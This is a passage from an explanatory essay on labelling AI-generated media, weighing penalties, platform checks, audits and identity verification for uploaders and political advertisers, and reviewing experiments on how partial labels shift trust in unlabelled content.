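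A platform can impose these penalties without finding out anyone's name. Suppose losing an account would cost its owner $2,000, and the platform notices half of the unlabelled videos and closes the account in a tenth of those cases. The expected penalty for each unlabelled video is $100, twice the cost of the label. But an account opened yesterday is worth almost nothing, so its owner can ignore the threat.

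*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post large amounts of AI media, often with automated tools. In one month the accounts posted 43,798 items, and 55% of these had no AI label or disclosure. TikTok had added its own label to only 1.38% of the posts, so nearly all the labels came from the creators.

Only 10% of the creators labelled their AI content consistently, and 29.6% never did. The other 60% labelled only some of it, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive, though a few may have labelled only their least convincing videos. Many had little TikTok income to lose. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers for the platform's reward programme, but only 13% of those accounts' posts qualified for payment.

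Even creators who openly say they use AI often omit the platform's AI label. A 2025 study by Kuipers, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, looked at videos whose creators had added an AI-related hashtag. Only 52% of those on YouTube Shorts and 38% on TikTok also had the label. These creators had already told viewers about the AI, so fear of losing viewers can hardly explain why they omitted it.

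Some uploaders may not know when the rule applies. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found labels on 53% of TikTok posts made entirely of AI imagery but only 17% of those that mixed it with ordinary footage.

Platforms could reduce careless omissions by asking every uploader a clear yes-or-no question about whether they used AI, and not letting them skip it. Answering takes no more effort than ignoring an optional box, and an uploader who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to lie. Violations would also become easier to prove. Under the U.S. Senate's AI Labeling Act, for example, courts could reduce damages for someone who had no reason to believe they were breaking the law. A person who had just answered "no" to the question would struggle to use that defence.

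### How often political advertisers disclose AI

Political advertisers are also easy to identify, and they have much more money at stake. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and over 70% of them did not disclose it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the share with a disclaimer as 27%, or about 59 videos.

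The share with a disclaimer fell as the list grew. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted 164 such advertisements by early September, 31% of them with a disclaimer. If the October list is the same list with 56 additions, only about 15% of the additions had a disclaimer.

The true share for all AI advertisements may be even lower, because the researchers found their examples partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which favored advertisements that had one. They also followed news reports and watched for AI visuals, but they say they must have missed many AI advertisements.

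However, the 73% without a disclaimer did not necessarily break the law, because no federal law requires one. Greenwood reports that the advertisements ran in 34 states and that only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. Many of the state laws apply only during a set period before an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, and they frequently exempt satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Some of the videos used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a speech he never gave. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would have to compare each video's content, date and location with the law that applied.

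Larger fines would matter more for these advertisers than for the small seller. The 220 videos cost an average of about $620,000 to run. If a disclaimer made such a video 10% less persuasive, the campaign would lose the equivalent of $62,000 in advertising, which is more than a $50,000 fine even if the campaign were certain to be fined. Campaigns have reason to fear such a loss, since 95% of likely voters in a survey Greenwood cites said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something they had never said.

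Enforcement can also be slow to start. Oregon's disclosure rules took effect before the 2024 election but were first tested in 2026, after a resident who was then running for Congress asked for an investigation into a set of videos, according to OPB (2026). A state that waits for complaints will notice the advertisements that anger a rival but may miss the rest, and a fine imposed after the election can't change the result.

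### Checking declarations against the file

China's labelling measures require platforms to compare the uploader's declaration with other evidence. If the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If only the uploader says so, the platform must tell them that the content may be AI-generated. If neither the metadata nor the uploader says so, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

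These checks raise the chance that someone notices a missing declaration, but that alone does little to deter a seller whom nobody can trace. If the chance rises from 50% to 90%, the expected penalty rises from $25 to $45, which is still less than the $50 cost of a label.

But the checks also reduce what the seller gains by staying silent. If the platform adds its own notice to 90% of undeclared AI videos, and that notice puts off as many viewers as the seller's label would have, a silent seller loses an average of $45 in business. With the expected penalty, staying silent costs $90, so declaring the use of AI is cheaper. The platform can add these notices without knowing who the seller is.

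A seller can avoid the checks by removing the metadata or using a model that adds none. If the platform's classifiers detect only 20% of these videos, silence costs the seller $10 in lost business and $10 in expected penalties, which makes lying profitable again.

People can also abuse declarations by declaring AI where there is none. A cautious uploader might declare it in everything, until viewers learn to ignore the notice. A politician's supporters might add an AI mark to a genuine video that embarrasses him. The U.S. Senate bill would ban knowingly false AI marks that are meant or likely to deceive. A court could triple the damages for someone who repeated the offence within three years of a judgment.

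### Random audits

A regulator that waits for complaints mostly sees posts that upset someone. Random audits give every post some chance of being checked, including those that viewers believed, which makes the regulator more likely to notice a missing label.

Audits work best against people who post a lot. The accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed averaged 124 posts in a month. If an auditor checked 1% of all posts at random, the chance of checking at least one post from an account with 124 posts would be 1 − 0.99^124, or about 71%. For someone who posted a single fake, the chance would be 1%.

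The ASA's influencer study shows how software can keep the work manageable. Of the posts selected for assessment, 3,734 came from the random accounts. A model set aside 1,715 of these as unlikely to be advertising, and staff reviewed the other 2,019. An auditor of AI media would also have to ask for the uploader's original or the AI tool's record.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring changes behaviour. The ASA had studied 122 of the accounts before, and the share of their advertisements with adequate disclosure rose from 35% in 2021 to 49% in 2024. The ASA attributes part of the rise to its own monitoring and enforcement. But it changed its method between the two studies and had no comparison group of accounts it had left alone, so some of the rise may have other causes.

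A poster can make audits less effective by spreading videos over many accounts and abandoning any that attracts attention. Stanusch and colleagues saw several TikTok operators change usernames or start again under new accounts with the same or similar content. Others may put the evidence where auditors don't check. In the ASA's travel study, 50 of 143 advertisements from travel influencers sent people to blogs with paid links that the posts had not disclosed. An uploader could also fake an "original" by filming an AI video on a screen with an ordinary camera.

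### Identity checks for advertisers

If a platform verifies who is paying before it accepts an advertisement, a regulator can trace the advertiser much more often. This change raised the expected penalty from $25 to $625. It is also easiest to make for paid content, because the platform already handles the payment.

The Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to sellers. ICPEN explains that influencers who count as traders must give a platform information that makes them traceable before they promote or sell goods there. In the same survey, 78% of the influencers were engaged in commercial activity but only 36% had registered as traders, which suggests that this requirement could make many more of them traceable.

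Fraudsters can buy stolen identity documents, hire someone to open an account, or set up a company with no assets. They can also take over an account that has passed the check, just as phishers now send mail from hijacked company mailboxes. Each of these methods costs money and may leave a trail, so the checks should discourage small frauds more than large ones.

A campaign can avoid advertiser checks by paying people to publish ordinary posts. Annabell describes a campaign that allegedly did this on TikTok before Romania's annulled presidential election of November 2024. It paid small influencers to ask viewers about their ideal president while listing qualities associated with one candidate, and many of them did not disclose the payment.

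Extending identity checks to everyone would close that gap but could endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. A platform could limit the danger by checking only advertisers and accounts that earn money, and by keeping names private unless a court orders their release. The mark in the file doesn't need to contain a name either, and the U.S. Senate bill explicitly lets providers leave out users' personal information.

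### The House bill's safe harbour

Platforms have to run most of these checks, so their incentives matter too. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which three members of the House reintroduced in April 2026, would require AI companies to mark images, video and audio. It would also forbid large platforms to strip the marks and require them to show users what the marks contain (S&P Global, 2026). A platform would be covered if it had at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users in three of the previous twelve months.

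The bill includes a safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. An industry group could write guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them, and the FTC would have 180 days to decide. Any company that followed the approved guidelines would count as compliant.

A safe harbour lowers the chance of being fined despite trying to comply, which the uploader's calculation left out. Suppose a platform that ignores the law has a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty. If the rules are vague, it might still have a 6% chance after a serious effort to comply, so the effort saves it only $40,000 on average. A safe harbour that reduces the 6% to zero raises the saving to $100,000. If the effort costs $70,000, it is worth making only with the safe harbour.

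The protection would not cover ordinary uploaders, and it could give platforms less reason to check them. If the guidelines required only a box for declaring AI, a platform could provide the box, ignore false answers, and keep its protection. Companies would have a reason to propose such guidelines, and the FTC would have six months to spot the weakness. The European audits show how this could happen, since auditors judged platforms compliant largely because the tool existed. X's auditor noted that the platform relied on users to report undisclosed promotions and recommended a proper label. According to Annabell, X declined, citing the auditor's favourable verdict.

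The Senate bill gives companies less control, because the FTC would specify the standards that earn protection. In either version, the FTC could also make the protection depend on results. Testers could regularly upload AI files with false declarations, after removing the marks from some of them. A platform that caught too few would lose its safe harbour until it improved. The testers would have to keep their accounts and files secret, or a platform could learn to recognise them and check only their uploads.

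## What people infer when a label is missing

In its 2005 report on the "ADV" label, the Federal Trade Commission warned that if internet providers deleted all email marked "ADV", their customers would never see the label and "would be confused as to whether the absence of a label" meant that a message was not fraudulent. The agency based this warning on interviews with the data company Experian and three internet providers, and cited no experiment. Consumer Action, an advocacy group, hoped instead that readers would associate "ADV" with law-abiding companies, which would make unlabelled advertising look worse.

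Partial labelling could work for email, because readers can usually recognise an advertisement without a label. Viewers often can't recognise an AI-generated photograph, and may take a missing label as a sign that it is real. If so, a law that gets only some AI media labelled makes the rest more convincing.

### How much a missing label should reassure a viewer

Suppose a share π of all content is AI-made, a share r of that has a label, and no genuine item has one by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is then

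π(1 − r)/(π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

The top of the fraction is the AI content without a label, and the bottom adds the genuine content. If π is 30%, the chance falls as labelling improves:

| Share of AI items with a label (r) | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

Viewers who know roughly what r is are therefore right to trust unlabelled pictures a little more once labels appear. But r is an average over all AI media, and most viewers care more about whether a picture is meant to deceive them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are AI-made and 30 of those are deceptive.

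| | No labels | 90% of AI items labelled, deceptive or not | 90% of AI items labelled, but none of the deceptive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled items | 1,000 | 730 | 730 |
| Of these, AI-made | 300 (30%) | 30 (4.1%) | 30 (4.1%) |
| Of these, deceptive | 30 (3%) | 3 (0.4%) | 30 (4.1%) |

In the last column, an unlabelled item is much less likely to be AI-made than before but more likely to be deceptive, because only harmless items have been labelled. If d is the share of all content that is deceptive AI media and s is the share of that media with a label, the chance that an unlabelled item is deceptive is d(1 − s)/(1 − πr). This is higher than d whenever s is lower than πr, the share of all content that has a label. In the example πr is 27%, so if fewer than 27% of the deceptive items have labels, people should trust unlabelled items less than before.

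### Warnings on false headlines

Psychologists first measured this kind of inference with fact-checks. After the 2016 U.S. election, Facebook began tagging some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) suggested that readers might assume fact-checkers had approved the untagged stories. It showed mathematically that a rational reader would trust an untagged headline more, whatever the reader already believed about the headline or the checkers. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the inference "actually perfectly rational", according to MIT News.

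In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people saw no tags, and others saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. People who saw no tags rated the false headlines 0.220 on average. Those who saw tags rated the tagged false headlines 0.187 and the untagged ones 0.229. Both effects are small, perhaps because the tag was easy to overlook.

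In the second study, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. The label was a red "FALSE" stamp, and a third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | Some "FALSE" stamps | Some "FALSE" and some "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
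| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamps made people more willing to share false headlines without stamps, and adding "TRUE" stamps more than offset this increase. The researchers had told participants that an unstamped headline might not have been checked, but 38% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps still thought checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds.

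Warnings can therefore do net harm if they reach too few false stories. If warnings lower belief in each tagged story by W and raise belief in each untagged one by U, average belief in false stories falls only if checkers tag more than U/(U + W) of them. Pennycook and colleagues put this threshold at about a third. The formula gives 6.4/(6.4 + 13.7), or 32%, for their sharing figures, but only about 21% for their accuracy ratings.

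### AI labels and the pictures around them

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about AI media early on and called it an "implied un-manipulated effect". No one tested it until some years later.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Six posts had real news photographs and six had images that were AI-made or altered. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened. One of the three groups saw no labels, and the other two saw labels on three of the six AI images.

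The labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much, though the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.100.

On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for AI images, though the second increase could be due to chance. The study was too small to show whether the two increases differ. This matters because, if belief rose only for real photographs, the labels helped people trust real images as well as doubt labelled AI ones. The study also provides little evidence about older people, since only four participants were 65 or over.

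With these results, U/(U + W) is about 17%, or 11% if U is the rise for AI images alone. Platforms already label a larger share of AI media than that in most tests, so partial labelling probably lowers belief in AI images on average. But the average again hides the deceptive ones. A forger who keeps every label off his pictures gets only the rise. (The calculation also assumes that the rise stays the same as coverage grows, whereas better coverage should make people trust unlabelled pictures more.)

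*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments in which a total of 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Again, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Other researchers found little or no effect. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that the total effect on later unlabelled AI images was close to zero. In their explanation, people took a missing label as a sign that a human had made the image, but seeing labelled fakes also made them more suspicious of everything, and the two reactions cancelled out. The near-zero total is the firmer result, because the sum of two such reactions is easier to measure than each one separately. Altay and Gilardi, who put AI labels on text headlines, found no effect on the unlabelled ones.

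In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the U.S. and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI image, and the last group saw labels, a third of which were wrong or missing.

People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, such as an old photograph with a misleading caption. Even perfect labelling can't prevent this error, because anyone in the accurately labelled group who inferred that an unlabelled image wasn't AI-generated was right. Their only mistake was to conclude that the caption was true. When some labels were missing, people were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images.

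Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into its position on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that is the difference between judging about 59% and 58% of posts correctly, so the harm was small and only just statistically significant.

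Many people also doubt pictures that have no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the news outlet about 10 percentage points lower, whether or not they were right. But the researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, so some of these people may have already distrusted the outlet.

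### What labels do to true content

Labels tend to make people doubt true stories illustrated with AI images, as well as false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels raised the share of people who correctly rejected false claims with AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%, but also made people less likely to accept true claims with AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels reduced belief in true posts and willingness to share them. Altay and Gilardi got the same result for true headlines, including ones written by people, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

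Some of this doubt is reasonable. Unlike a photograph, an AI-generated picture of a flood isn't evidence that the flood happened, so a viewer who learns that the picture is synthetic should judge the claim by the accompanying text and its source. Viewers are mistaken if they treat the label as evidence that there was no flood.

The effect also seems to depend on the kind of content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave people arguments about four policies, such as importing drugs and paying college athletes, with a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human expert, or no label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved the views of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that the labels made no difference although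 most people believed them. The labels may not have mattered because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a random sample of British adults, an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but did not change readers' support for the policy in question or their general concern about misinformation.

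Two results don't fit. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels convinced people an image was AI-made without changing how true they thought it was. The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. That would be the worst outcome for a labelling law, but the evidence for it is one fairly small study, and the larger ones found that labels reduced belief in false posts or left it unchanged.

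*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an older experiment that may explain some of the variation. Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles and said that either AI or the host had written them. Attributing profiles to AI reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Social media feeds also mix the two, so labels may have more effect there than in a study where every item has the same origin.

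### Whether the wording matters

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels on misleading AI images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post, so the experiments couldn't measure whether labels affect how people respond to unlabelled posts or to true ones.

| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
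| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Generated with AI and could mislead people | −0.34 |

The last figure comes from the second experiment and the others from the first, so it isn't strictly comparable with them. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief more than "AI-Generated" did, but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

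Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", which lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. But the "Misleading" label also explained that the image was AI-generated, so both groups learned this. German users may have treated either label as a reason for caution.

Stronger wording suits deceptive images but would be unfair to an honest illustration. A platform can add "AI-generated" automatically when it finds a mark in the file, but a person has to judge whether a picture is misleading, which takes time. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook needed over three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until then, the story circulated untagged among tagged ones.

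### What would make a missing label informative

A missing label would be good evidence that an item is not deceptive only if nearly all deceptive items had labels. In the example where 27% of all content has a label, platforms would have to label about 93% of deceptive items to make an unlabelled item a tenth as likely to be deceptive as the average item.

No current system comes close to this. Even in the September 2026 tests, platforms labelled only about three-fifths of the uploads, and forgers can avoid labels. Viewers would also need to know how complete the labelling was, and they judge this poorly. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the participants who saw a label on every AI image said they had noticed unlabelled ones, though the question may have prompted that answer.

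A more realistic aim is to stop people reading anything into a missing label. Explaining the policy isn't enough, since many of the headline readers assumed checkers had verified the unstamped stories even after the researchers told them otherwise. Labels on genuine items worked better, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label for the same purpose. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" when signed metadata supports it, but few genuine videos have such metadata.

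Labels on genuine media would also have a drawback. When some true headlines had a "TRUE" stamp, people's willingness to share true headlines without one fell from about 41% to 35%. People could similarly lose trust in a bystander's unsigned video of a real event.
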